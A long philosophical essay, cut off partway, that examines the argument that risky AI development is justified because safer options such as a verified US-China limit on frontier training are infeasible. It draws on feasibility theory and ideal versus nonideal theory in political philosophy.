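# Political feasibility and the claim that risky AI is necessary

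## The argument that risky AI is necessary because safer options are infeasible

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a necessity claim is the claim that a risky course is justified because no acceptable safer course would achieve the same benefit or prevent the same harm. The risk is catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to build a biological weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

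Anyone who takes numbers like that seriously and still wants to build risky AI needs to explain why a safer option would not do. Safer options include a halt (nobody trains more capable AI for a period), a slowdown (training continues at a limited pace), narrower AI made for one job, and measures that don't involve AI. One common reply is that all of these are politically infeasible because governments will not agree or rivals will cheat.

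Feasibility is whether, or how far, a given agent could bring about a given outcome by a given time. Political philosophers gave the idea little sustained attention until recently. In *The feasibility issue*, Nicholas Southwood warns against both overestimating and underestimating what is feasible. The failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century show what happens when people ignore the limits of institutions and human motivation. Mistaken beliefs that something is infeasible also lead people to settle for too little, close debates early and excuse politicians who could have done better.

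### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. There is a great harm to avert or a great good to secure.
2. Advanced AI would avert the harm or secure the good, at some risk of catastrophe.
3. Every safer alternative is infeasible.
4. Infeasible options drop out of the comparison.
5. So the risk is justified.

Even if the safer options are infeasible, the conclusion follows only if the risky option is also better than doing nothing. For that, the harm must be severe enough, and AI likely enough to cure it, to outweigh the danger. Defenders of the argument tend to assume this.

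The argument depends mostly on premises three and four. A person can accept that climate change is terrible and that advanced AI would fix it, and still refuse the gamble because another solution is less dangerous. Premise three is that the other solutions are infeasible, and premise four is that we should disregard infeasible options. If we reject either premise, we have to consider the safer alternative again, and it starts with an advantage because by definition it pursues the same end with less risk.

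Premise three is a factual claim and premise four is an ethical one, so they need different kinds of support. Evidence about treaties, chip factories, elections and how governments behave bears on premise three, which can be true in one decade and false in the next. No opinion poll or intelligence report could confirm premise four. People who argue for risky AI usually defend premise three without discussing premise four, presumably because premise four sounds like common sense.

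### Two versions of the claim

In the first version of the argument, AI is needed to solve a problem that exists apart from AI, such as a warming climate or an incurable disease, because people will not solve it otherwise. The options that supposedly fail are measures that use no AI or a more modest kind.

In the second version of the argument, we must build AI because others will build it anyway. The harm to avoid is AI in the wrong hands, and the supposedly infeasible options are halting or slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, comes close to this version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He denies, however, that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

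The two versions of the argument need separate answers, because refuting one can leave the other intact. Proving that solar panels and batteries are sufficient does not address the concern about a rival's data centres. A treaty that actually bound every developer would defeat the second version, but it would be bad news for someone who accepts the first, because it would delay the cure.

The second version also rests on a disputed prediction that if one side slows, the other will carry on and take the lead. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an anonymous explainer by josefely (2026), accepts this prediction and holds that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests otherwise. It puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind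 if they could not follow so closely. They stay close partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose that this and similar techniques put China six months further ahead than it would otherwise be. If American companies then held back each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have six months' less fresh material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Direct restrictions on American companies, such as a cap on their computing power, would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The 13-month figure is uncertain because nobody has observed Chinese developers working under those conditions. Still, even if they would build the technology anyway, it is unclear how fast they would do so without American models to follow.

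Within the AI industry, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged his colleagues in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) is coming whatever anyone does, according to Common Dreams.

### Eric Schmidt's bet on AI and the climate

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, gave a clear example of the first version on 1 October 2024. He was speaking in Washington at the first AI+Energy Summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that he funds, as the technology newsletter Disconnect pointed out. Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) cited a McKinsey forecast that data centres' electricity demand would roughly double, from 17 gigawatts in 2023 to 35 in 2030. The Biden administration was then aiming for a carbon-neutral power sector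 by 2035 and a net-zero economy by 2050.

Schmidt granted that better batteries and power lines would help, but expected AI's energy needs to far exceed those savings. When the presenters pressed him on whether the industry could meet those needs without giving up on conservation, he answered that the climate goals would be missed "anyway because we're not organized to do it". He acknowledged that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Business Insider made a stronger claim in its headline, that we are "never" going to meet the goals, but did not repeat it in the body of the article. The trade site ITPro also reports the milder wording and quotes Schmidt as opening with "My own opinion is", so he offered it as a judgement, not a finding.

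Schmidt's argument contains all the premises in compressed form. Climate change is the harm and AI is the remedy. The danger he conceded was extra emissions, not an AI catastrophe, so his argument shares the form of the argument about risky AI but not its stakes. His remark about organisation is premise three. He never states premise four, but it is implicit in the choice he offers, which is either to bet on AI or to constrain it and have the problem. He leaves out a third option, in which people constrain AI's energy use and cut emissions by other means.

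Schmidt's critics attacked different premises. Rebecca Solnit (2024), in *Is it worse to have no climate solutions*, attacked the third. She wrote that the solutions exist and keep getting cheaper, and that on many days that year California had met more than 100 per cent of its electricity needs from sun, wind and water. Her strongest point was that a man worth about $23 billion who believes that we are not organised could spend some of his time and money on organising us. Solnit read his remark as a way of excusing himself. Schmidt could help to remove some of the obstacle he named, and the same objection is a good one to raise against anyone with power who pleads infeasibility.

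Gary Marcus's *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* mostly disputes the second premise. Marcus argued that the benefits of AI were promises, while the environmental harm from ever larger models was much better supported, and that Schmidt had a financial stake in the bet. He also accused Schmidt of conflating different kinds of AI. The massive funding was going to the large language models behind chatbots, which were using the power, rather than to specialised systems that might help with the climate. Funding those systems is a safer alternative that Schmidt had not considered, let alone shown to be infeasible. Marcus also relied on the failure of the models of the day at river-crossing puzzles, which has aged badly. By November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic was claiming, so far without verification, to have found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's chatbot.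 But Marcus's complaint about the missing alternative does not depend on how capable chatbots are.

Sherif Elsayed-Ali (2025) made probably the most damaging reply, because it grants Schmidt nearly everything. He observed that many of the technologies for net zero already exist, and that conflicting political and economic interests hold up their spread. Even if AI matched human abilities across the board within five years and delivered working nuclear fusion or better solar cells, the same interests would hold up those inventions too. So if premise three is true for political reasons, those reasons also count against premise two. Schmidt's defenders can answer that cheaper technology weakens political resistance, and Elsayed-Ali himself allows that the existing tools could be more affordable. But then the size of AI's contribution depends on how much of the obstacle is price and how much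 is politics, and Schmidt had attributed the obstacle to organisation. Elsayed-Ali also proposed a tax on data-centre emissions and compulsory disclosure, which would constrain AI's footprint without giving up on AI.

### A limit agreed by the United States and China

The discussion of the second version uses one example throughout. It compares building AI at the present pace with a verified limit on frontier AI training, agreed by the United States and China and lasting several years. Training is the computation that produces a new model, "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, and "verified" means that each government can check what the other is doing.

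Some people have begun to work out what such a limit might look like. Shlomit Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without the two countries having to trust each other. In early October 2026, over two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic design, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The result would be a halt of perhaps ten years. Two of the researchers explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They think it has a chance because training takes enormous infrastructure and a few companies dominate the supply of chips.

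Neither government has agreed to anything of the kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), described a dialogue about testing methods and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in China later that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has also said he opposes any global rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. American voters may be less of an obstacle than their president. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, though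 people who think it is developing too fast may not support a treaty with China.

### "Ought implies can", and four words that people confuse

Premise four draws its appeal from the old principle that "ought implies can", meaning that an agent is obliged to do only what it is able to do. If a swimmer is drowning and you cannot swim, you have no duty to swim out to her, though you may well have a duty to shout for help. Since "she ought to do it" implies "she can do it", it follows by contraposition that "she cannot do it" implies "it is not the case that she ought to do it".

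The philosophy paper *The Concept of Feasibility* describes a "common view" that infeasibility alone rules out a political proposal. Premise four applies this view to AI. The premise seems most plausible when "infeasible" is meant strictly, but in ordinary talk the word often stands for one of three weaker complaints.

An action is infeasible in the ordinary sense when trying gives no real prospect of success. Brain surgery is infeasible for someone with no medical training, even though by a freak of luck they might make every correct movement. A parent who likes to sleep in will almost certainly not get up on Saturday for a daughter's hockey match, but doing so is perfectly feasible. Selling the house to pay for an operation is costly, but a family can do it and perhaps should. Eating cake for breakfast every day is easy, cheap and, in some households, likely, and the only objection is that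 it is undesirable.

Only infeasibility is a reason to rule out an option before weighing it. Southwood argues that people should leave infeasible ideas out of their deliberations but may need to consider very expensive ones, since the alternatives may be more expensive still. The same reasoning applies to the US-China limit. "Trump would never sign it" is about likelihood, "it would wreck the stock market" is about cost, and "it would freeze medical progress" is about desirability. Any of these might be a good objection, but none shows that the limit is infeasible, so a defender of risky AI can't leave it out of the comparison on these grounds.

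Even in the strict sense, whether something is feasible depends on what we hold fixed, as *The Concept of Feasibility* points out. Suppose a small party with a handful of seats in parliament wants participatory democracy. If we hold fixed voters' present preferences and the present balance of parties, the goal is out of reach, and that may be reason enough not to spend the year seeking a parliamentary majority. It is a much weaker reason not to campaign, because campaigning is an attempt to change those facts. In the same way, a limit on AI training may be infeasible given both governments' current policies but feasible for people who set out to change those policies. The argument for risky AI works only if premises three and four are both true in the same sense of "infeasible".

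### What a judge of the claim has to ask

Six questions follow, and their order matters, because a later one often has no clear answer until the earlier ones have theirs.

1. Which question does the claim answer? "What would a just or safe world do about AI?" and "What should this government do next year, given how the others behave?" can have different answers.
2. What kind of obstacle stands in the way? A law of physics would block the US-China limit for good, but a missing inspection agency would not.
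3. Whose inability is it? A company, a state, a pair of states and humanity as a whole differ in what they can do, and some of them may not be agents at all.
4. Is it that they cannot act, or that they will not?
5. If they did try, how likely would they be to succeed, and by when?
6. Supposing the safer option really is infeasible, what follows? It may leave the comparison altogether, or it may still give someone a reason to work towards it.

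## Which question is being asked: ideal and nonideal theory

"No government will agree to limit AI" and "a well-run world would limit AI" can both be true, because the first is a prediction about governments as they are and the second is a judgement about how the world ought to be. Arguments about risky AI can easily slide from one to the other. Political philosophers distinguish the two using terms that come mostly from John Rawls.

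### Strict and partial compliance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls divided the theory of justice into an ideal and a nonideal part. Ideal theory describes what justice requires, assuming that everyone does their part (strict compliance) and that society is rich and developed enough to be just (favourable conditions). Nonideal theory drops one or both assumptions. When some people don't do their part, philosophers call this partial compliance.

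Strict compliance is plainly false of the real world, but Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, quotes the philosopher A. John Simmons on why theorists should assume it. If we compare two societies governed by different principles and everyone complies in both, any difference in the results must come from the principles. If we allow a "normal" amount of lawbreaking, the results also depend on the lawbreaking, and we no longer know what we are comparing.

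The two assumptions can fail separately. If nobody knew how to check what a data centre was computing, the US-China limit on AI training would fail because of unfavourable conditions, even between honest governments. If inspectors knew how to check but one government hid a data centre from them, the limit would fail because of partial compliance. Only the second failure involves wrongdoing, so anyone who says a limit can't work because rivals will cheat is accusing those rivals as well as making a forecast.

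### Three meanings of "ideal"

The political philosopher Laura Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, argues that people in this debate often talk past each other because they use "ideal" in three senses. An ideal theory can be one that assumes full compliance, one that is utopian rather than realistic, or one that describes an end state rather than the transition to it.

Under partial compliance, I have to decide what to do when others don't do their share. I could do my share, do more, or do less, and Valentini doubts that any one of these is always right. A rich woman whose neighbours give nothing to the poor should probably give more than her share, since she can help more people at little cost to herself. A man who campaigns five hours a week for reform may not need to do more, because the campaign needs more people rather than more of his time. A man may not need to protest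 at all against the unjust jailing of an activist if he would be protesting alone, since he would bring hostility on himself without freeing the activist.

The lone protester is the most useful of these cases to someone who defends building risky AI, because it suggests that a company needn't hold back if its restraint would achieve nothing. But the protester only stays at home and doesn't help to jail the activist, while a company that joins a race to build dangerous systems may add to the danger. The company therefore can't justify joining just by arguing that restraint would be futile. It has to show that the world is better off with it in the race.

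Utopian and realistic theories differ in how many facts they take as given. Valentini supposes that justice requires the rich to give away 60 per cent of their income. If we take their selfishness as given, we might recommend 1 per cent, which they might actually pay. We may then forget that we chose this figure because they are selfish, and think that people who pay it have done all they should. Similarly, a channel for reporting AI incidents could be worth having but fall far short of what the two governments owe everyone else.

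Valentini, following Joseph Carens, proposes that a theory's purpose should determine whether it takes existing injustices as given. A standard for measuring how far a society falls short shouldn't accommodate that society's injustices, but advice meant to work next month should take them into account.

Southwood adds that a theory's assumptions are separate from its demands. A theorist might assume, unrealistically, that all states are honest and conclude that they should tell each other about accidents, which is feasible. Another might start from realistic assumptions and still demand something infeasible, such as perfect inspection of every data centre by January. So a critic can't show that a proposal is infeasible just by pointing out that its author started from idealised assumptions.

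### Whether we need to know the ideal

The contrast between end states and transitions has caused a long dispute. Rawls thought we need the ideal first, because without it reform has no aim. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed. He argued that we can see that ending racial discrimination makes a society more just without having a picture of perfect justice, just as we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of Everest. He also argued that the picture wouldn't be enough, because we would still need a way to measure how far each imperfect society falls short of it.

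In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons defends Rawls and interprets nonideal theory as the search for a route to the ideal. A policy must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and he judges the last two by the policy's place in a strategy for ending injustice altogether. On this view, knowing which of two options is more just settles the choice only if both are on equally feasible paths to the ideal. Sometimes we should choose the option that seems worse now because the other would block progress toward the ideal.

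Sen's approach lets both sides of the AI debate make their case without first describing an ideal. Those who want to build can compare building AI to limiting it without discussing perfect world government. Their critics don't need a blueprint for just AI governance to argue that a slower pace would be safer.

But Simmons's worry about closed paths seems especially serious for AI. If people build a system that they can't control, they may not get to correct the mistake, whereas a limit can expire. Defenders of building can answer that a limit might also close a path, if a rival cheated for several years and gained a permanent lead. Either way, comparing the two options by their results next year would miss the most important difference between them, so we need to look further ahead. I doubt that this takes a complete theory of the ideal. A rough idea of which outcomes are irreversible would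 give us most of what we need.

Some philosophers take a similar middle position. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) denies that ideal theory is redundant but agrees with Sen that theorists should prioritize changes that would make the world more just. Hendrix suggests that the ideal is logically prior but need not come first in time, so people may do best to start with injustices they already know how to fight.

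### Can a principle be true if nobody will ever follow it?

G. A. Cohen thought that justice does not depend on any facts, not even facts about scarcity or selfishness. Facts matter when we decide what to do, because then we have to balance justice against other values and consider what we can achieve. He wrote that a just distribution may be unattainable because "powerful people will block it". In that case we do well to settle for something else, but settling for it does not make it just.

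David Estlund's position is narrower. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that justice can't require a society to do what it is unable to do, but he denies that justice is limited by what people can bring themselves to do. So a standard can be correct even if nobody will ever meet it, as long as they could. If both governments could keep to an AI limit but never will, their failure isn't evidence that they have no duty to keep to it.

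On the other side, Rawls designed his principles for people with limited altruism and moderately scarce resources. Political realists say that even he assumed too much goodwill, and that peace and order should come before justice. Philip Pettit, quoted by Southwood, complains that theories with infeasible demands "often seem like moral fantasies". In his 1998 work on the feasibility condition in political theory, Juha Räikkä drew attention to the moral harm involved in moving to a new political order. A just order that people could reach quickly only through civil war might fail on that ground.

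Part of this disagreement may be about the word "justice". Cohen used it for the pure value and used "rules of regulation" for what we should adopt after considering the facts. Rawls used "justice" for roughly what Cohen called rules of regulation. Valentini thinks the name matters because we usually treat principles of justice as especially stringent and as a source of rights. I think she is right in the case of AI. If people have a right that others not gamble with their lives, then a developer who gambles wrongs them, even in a country where a ban has no chance of passing.

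### A tempting compromise

A possible compromise is that feasibility limits what a state ought to do all things considered, but not what it ought to do as a matter of justice. Someone who defends risky AI could then accept that justice may well call for a limit, but argue that a limit is infeasible and so, all things considered, we should build.

Southwood, in *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’*, finds this combination in Cohen and Carens and, more tentatively, in Estlund. He argues that it can't be right. His argument uses three claims:

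1. A state ought, all things considered, to do something only if doing it is feasible.
2. A state can have a duty of justice to do something infeasible.
3. If a state has a duty of justice to do something, then it ought to do it all things considered, unless weighty enough considerations count against it.

The first two claims are the compromise. The third seems modest, since it allows other values to outweigh justice.

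Now suppose that Australia has a duty of justice to end all social hierarchies, but that doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef, which outweighs the duty. Suppose also that ending the hierarchies is infeasible for an unrelated reason: the United States would invade. Then the reef ceases to be at risk. Nothing now outweighs the duty, so by the third claim Australia ought to end the hierarchies, all things considered. By the first claim, ending them is therefore feasible. But the United States would still invade, so ending them is still infeasible.

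Southwood considers three ways out. The first is to amend the third claim so that a duty of justice carries over only if it is feasible to fulfil. He replies that it is then mysterious what the all-things-considered "ought" is, since it no longer depends only on what all the reasons together support. The second is to treat infeasibility as itself a decisive reason against acting. But a quadriplegic does not count his paralysis as a reason against going surfing, because he has no decision to make about whether to go. The third is to define the infeasible as whatever costs too much, so that saving the reef does make the reform more feasible. This fails because even people who include costs in feasibility accept that some things, such as squaring the circle, are infeasible for reasons that have nothing to do with cost.

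The replies to the second and third escapes seem convincing to me, but the reply to the first is weaker. If the all-things-considered "ought" is meant to settle what to do, it makes sense for it to apply only to things one can do, and the amendment is not so mysterious. Southwood would answer that this builds feasibility into one "ought" by definition without explaining why justice should be different. So the compromise may survive, but its defenders need to explain that difference.

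If it fails, one of its two halves must be given up, and Southwood does not say which. If duties of justice also lapse when they are infeasible, a defender of risky AI who could prove infeasibility would be in a stronger position than before, because the governments would have no duty of justice to impose a limit. If instead feasibility does not limit even the all-things-considered "ought", proving that a limit is infeasible would not show that the governments have no duty to impose one.

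He also suspects that the compromise is appealing because "requires" is ambiguous. The word can state a condition, as in "being a bachelor requires being unmarried", or a demand, as in "the law requires drivers to wear seat belts". So "a safe world requires a limit on AI training" could mean either that no world without a limit counts as safe, or that governments have a duty to impose one. Showing that a limit is infeasible doesn't refute the first claim, and someone can accept that claim without accepting the second.

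### What to do given that people won't do what they should

Estlund's idea of a concessive requirement shows where claims about necessity fit. Professor Procrastinate is asked to write a review. He ought to accept and write it, and he could, but if he accepts he will put it off and never finish. Given that he won't write it, he ought to decline so that someone else can. This requirement is concessive because it takes his failure for granted.

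In symbols, with O for "he ought", we have O(accept and write) and also O(not accept, given not write). These are consistent, since the first doesn't imply that he ought to accept even if he won't write. Estlund applies the same reasoning to a society that ought to build good institutions and comply with them. If its people won't comply, perhaps it ought not to build them. Similarly, perhaps both sides ought to sign an AI treaty and keep it, but ought not to sign it if one side will secretly break it.

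The argument that we must build risky AI because others will build it anyway is also concessive. It assumes that people won't do something they ought to do, such as agree to a limit and keep to it, and recommends a second-best response. That is a respectable way to reason, and we do the same when we lock our doors because of burglars. But the safer options can be concessive too, and the US-China limit already is, since governments that never cheated wouldn't need inspectors. So we can't decide whether to build or to inspect just by conceding that people behave badly.

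According to *Precis of Utopophobia*, the concessive requirement is subordinate, meaning that it arises only because of a violation and "evaporates" if the violation ends. The professor's reason to decline disappears if he is going to write, just as a developer's reason to race disappears if its rivals are going to stop. A developer who sincerely argues from necessity should therefore hope that negotiations succeed. A developer that lobbies against a treaty while citing the lack of one as its excuse is helping to preserve the situation it claims forces it to race.

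Meeting the concessive requirement also does not undo the earlier wrong. If the professor declines, he does the best thing given his laziness, but he still hasn't accepted and written. Estlund explicitly denies that such ideal requirements apply only if other people meet theirs; they already apply, as part of what is required of us. So if Washington refused to negotiate a limit it could have obtained, building AI with great care afterwards would be better than building it carelessly, but would not make up for the refusal. If Washington had negotiated in good faith and Beijing had refused, the wrong would be Beijing's.

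It also matters who makes the concession. Southwood points out that a journal editor who knows the professor's habits can reasonably send the paper to someone else, but that the case is different when the professor cites his own habits as a reason to decline. We want to tell him to write the review. A small country preparing for a race between the two powers is in the editor's position. Washington is in the editor's position when it considers Beijing's conduct, but in the professor's when it considers its own. If each government treats the other's refusal as given, each may be responding sensibly while the two together fail to do what they both should.

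### One limit, three questions

The first question is what just world governance would look like. In answering it, we may hold fixed the laws of nature, some scarcity, limited altruism and perhaps honest disagreement about what is fair, but not Donald Trump's opposition to global rules or anyone's readiness to cheat, because those are among the things we are judging. The objection that China would break an agreement therefore doesn't apply, since the question assumes that everyone keeps agreements. Such a world wouldn't necessarily limit AI, because nobody would use it to build a biological weapon and inspectors would be unnecessary. But well-meaning people can still lose control of an AI system, so a just world might well develop AI slowly for that reason alone. Its people would also have to ask whether two countries may take such a risk on behalf of all the others.

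As a target for the next decade, the limit has to pass Simmons's tests. It is reasonable to assume that the United States and China will remain rivals, that neither will take the other's word and that some people will try to cheat, so the limit needs verification. It isn't reasonable to assume that inspection methods, public opinion or leaders will stay the same, since the United States will hold at least two presidential elections in that time. Judging the plan to switch chip factories to inference-only chips, for instance, means asking whether governments could carry it out by the 2030s and whether it would leave them better placed to control AI afterwards.

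The necessity claim is strongest when the question is about next year's policy. An adviser in Washington has to take as given the existing stock of chips, the lack of an inspectorate, and the best available forecast of what Beijing will do. She may also have to take the president's views as given, because she can't change them by January. But the president can't take his own opposition as given, because it is his decision, and his unwillingness to agree gives him no reason not to agree.

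If a full limit is out of reach by next year, even the adviser can't conclude from this that America should keep building at the present pace. She still has to compare that pace with a smaller American slowdown, a limited agreement on the most dangerous kinds of training, and trials of the inspection methods that a later limit would need.

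## What kind of obstacle it is: hard and soft constraints

People call a US-China limit on AI training "infeasible" because of obstacles of quite different kinds. Nobody can make published algorithms secret again. Inspectors lack good tools for finding secret training runs. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president dislikes global rules.

### Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's two tests

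*Political Feasibility*, by Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), gives the best-known way of sorting obstacles. A hard constraint rules an outcome out whatever anyone does, while a soft constraint makes the outcome less likely but can change. The paper gives a test for each, in which X and Y are agents, φ is an action and Z is the circumstances.

- The binary test: it is feasible for X to bring about outcome O by doing φ in Z only if X's doing so is compatible with every hard constraint.
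- The scalar test: it is more feasible for X to bring about O₁ than for Y to bring about O₂ if, given the soft constraints, X would be more likely to succeed on trying than Y would. In symbols, P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries).

Hard constraints are facts about what is logically, conceptually or naturally impossible. A policy of giving every citizen more than the average national income fails the binary test because it contradicts itself (an example from Lawford-Smith 2012, *Understanding Political Feasibility*). A plan to prevent the Second World War by travelling back in time to kill Hitler also fails the test (an example from Silva 2019, *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*).

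Soft constraints include money, institutions, culture and other people's motives. Silva's main example is American health care. The United States has the resources for a fairer and cheaper system, and Britain and Switzerland already run such systems on quite different models. Political culture and vested interests prevent reform, but persuasion and bargaining could overcome them.

An agent's own reluctance does not count as a soft constraint, because in the scalar test we assume that the agent tries. Beijing's reluctance is therefore a soft constraint on what Washington can do, though Washington's own reluctance is not.

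Almost every political proposal passes the binary test, so Lawford-Smith considers a purely yes-or-no notion of feasibility "all but useless" in politics. The scalar test only ranks options, so it excludes none. On this account, premise four of the argument for risky AI (that infeasible options drop out of the comparison) holds only for options that break a hard constraint. The US-China limit doesn't break one, because no law of logic or nature stops two governments from capping the size of training runs. Poor prospects would count against the limit in the comparison, but the size of the catastrophe it might prevent counts in its favour.

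### Feasible now and feasible later

Both tests have to specify a time, because someone may be able to do later what they can't do now. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class today and learn to speak it later. Australians who haven't registered can't vote now, but registering takes one online form, so it would be strange to say they can't feasibly vote in the next election.

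Knowledge also changes. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, points out that space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century relative to the knowledge of the time, although the laws of physics allowed it. Someone who says that governments can't verify a limit on AI training may mean that no method could ever work, or only that engineers haven't built one yet. Hamlin compares the second situation to a disease we can't yet eradicate because there is no vaccine. If a vaccine may be possible, that is a reason to fund research, though the money then isn't available for other things.

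Without a date, claims about feasibility are too easy for either side to make. A supporter of the limit can say it will be feasible eventually and an opponent can say it is infeasible today without contradicting each other.

### Three accounts of feasibility

Philosophers also disagree about what makes something feasible, and an argument for risky AI can succeed on one account and fail on another.

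Juha Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller hold that an outcome is feasible if the agent can achieve it without undue cost. According to Southwood, Räikkä and Buchanan mean costs that are in fact bad, while Miller considers the cost undue if people could achieve the outcome only by going against their own fundamental values and convictions. A halt to AI training could be infeasible in this sense just because it would ruin investors or delay a cure for cancer.

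Lawford-Smith has a good counterexample. A vineyard's grapes need picking, but the nearest people who can do it live several countries away. Flying them in might cost far more than the grapes are worth, but it is feasible, just as it is feasible to fly a neurosurgeon across the world for an operation.

Cost-based accounts also risk being circular, because "achievable without undue cost" sounds a lot like "feasible without undue cost". In unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer, Southwood found that people are reluctant to call something feasible when it has serious costs, but that this reluctance can disappear once someone states the costs openly. This suggests they had been using "infeasible" to hint at the costs.

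Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, explains that people who call anarchism infeasible usually mean that a society couldn't get rid of its state and also keep people safe, not that it couldn't get rid of its state at all. Similarly, someone who calls a halt infeasible may mean that a country can't have both a halt and rapid growth, which is an objection to the growth it would lose.

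A second family of accounts, which includes the scalar test, defines feasibility by the chance of success. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) point out that the parent who sleeps through his daughter's hockey match misses it only because he won't try to go. They therefore propose that an action is feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By this standard, the Australian government could feasibly resettle refugees in Australia instead of offshore, even though it is strongly disposed not to try, but ending recreational drug use is not feasible because the government would be unlikely to succeed however hard it tried.

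The counterexamples to this account involve agents who can't bring themselves to try, such as a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish keeps him from rescuing someone he could easily save. The rescue is feasible on this account, which many people find wrong. Wiens (2014) gives a more political case in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*. When the stakes are high and nobody has assurance that others will cooperate, even well-meaning governments may be too afraid to go first. Wiens thinks this may be how international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. If Washington and Beijing are in the same position, inspections would not only catch cheats but also give each side the assurance it needs to try.

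Wiens's own account defines feasibility by what is possible given present resources. He borrows the economist's production possibility frontier, which marks the combinations of goods that an economy can produce with the labour, materials and techniques it has. Wiens extends "resources" to cover institutions, technology and motivation as well as money. He then describes each possible world at a time t by four things:

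w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here r is the stock of resources, v the ways of converting one resource into another, c the causal processes by which people use resources to change society, and s the resulting state of affairs. To find out whether we could reach a given state by a certain date, we first ask which stocks of resources we could build from our current one. Money and technology can produce better institutions, for example, but only to some extent. Then we ask whether any of those stocks would let us reach the state in time. If none would, the state is infeasible.

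A reform also has to meet all its requirements together. In Wiens's example, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A country might be able to supply each of these separately but not all at once, because supplying one uses up what it needs for another. A limit on AI could fail this way if the few engineers who understand AI chips all became inspectors, leaving nobody to design the monitoring equipment.

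Winning ten lotteries in one day is compatible with everybody's present resources, but nobody would call it feasible. Wiens avoids this counterexample by claiming only that his condition is necessary for feasibility. Southwood also objects that the account explains motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated, which is as puzzling as feasibility itself.

Of the three accounts, Wiens's probably offers the most to a defender of risky AI, since it counts a lack of political will, including the agent's own, as a constraint. But it rules out only what people are incapable of choosing, so much of what they merely don't choose remains feasible. The defender would have to show that no available series of steps leads to a limit by the date in question. Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term.

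Southwood's later paper, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, rejects all the main accounts of feasibility and starts instead from the role the idea plays in deliberation. If we can't end poverty, it makes no sense for us to decide either to end it or not to end it. We can use this to check what politicians say. A government that considers a limit on AI and decides against it has treated the limit as feasible, even if its spokesman later calls it infeasible.

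### Whether the line between hard and soft holds

Wiens objects that the two tests separate constraints that belong together. He argues that money, institutions and culture have hard limits too, because we can only get so much of them and using them for one goal leaves less for others. Ordinary usage seems to support him. When Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that beginning African free trade in 2017 was not feasible because conditions would not be right, he wasn't claiming that it would break a law of nature.

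Silva defends the distinction. He replies that if an economic limit is hard, it was always a hard constraint, and the binary test already covers it. A theory that needs an infinite amount of money fails that test. But some economic limits being hard doesn't make them all hard, and American health care is still a soft constraint.

Silva adds that resources belong to particular agents. A group of volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between campaigning for health care and campaigning for electoral reform, but a senator who wants to make a health bill more likely to pass only has to vote for it. She might lose the next election as a result, but that risk doesn't make her unable to vote for the bill. Silva also thinks it bizarre to ask whether we can achieve all our goals together before asking whether we can achieve one of them. To find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday,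 he doesn't need to know whether he could also cook all his other favourite dishes that day.

Silva seems to be right about the definitions, but Wiens's objection still raises a problem of evidence, because hard and soft constraints may be distinct even if we can't tell where the line between them is. Lawford-Smith observes that people could once have asked whether ending slavery was feasible, and that we know the answer only because somebody ended it. She says we can only make more or less educated guesses about abolishing nuclear weapons or factory farms. So anyone who treats a political obstacle to an AI limit as hard is also guessing, and should give reasons for thinking it won't change.

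### A highway through a park

American highway law provides an example of an official having to separate feasibility from cost. Congress barred the use of federal money for highways through public parks unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the plan did everything possible to minimise the harm. In the late 1960s the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, approved a route for Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis without explaining why he thought there was no such alternative. A citizens' group sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1971.

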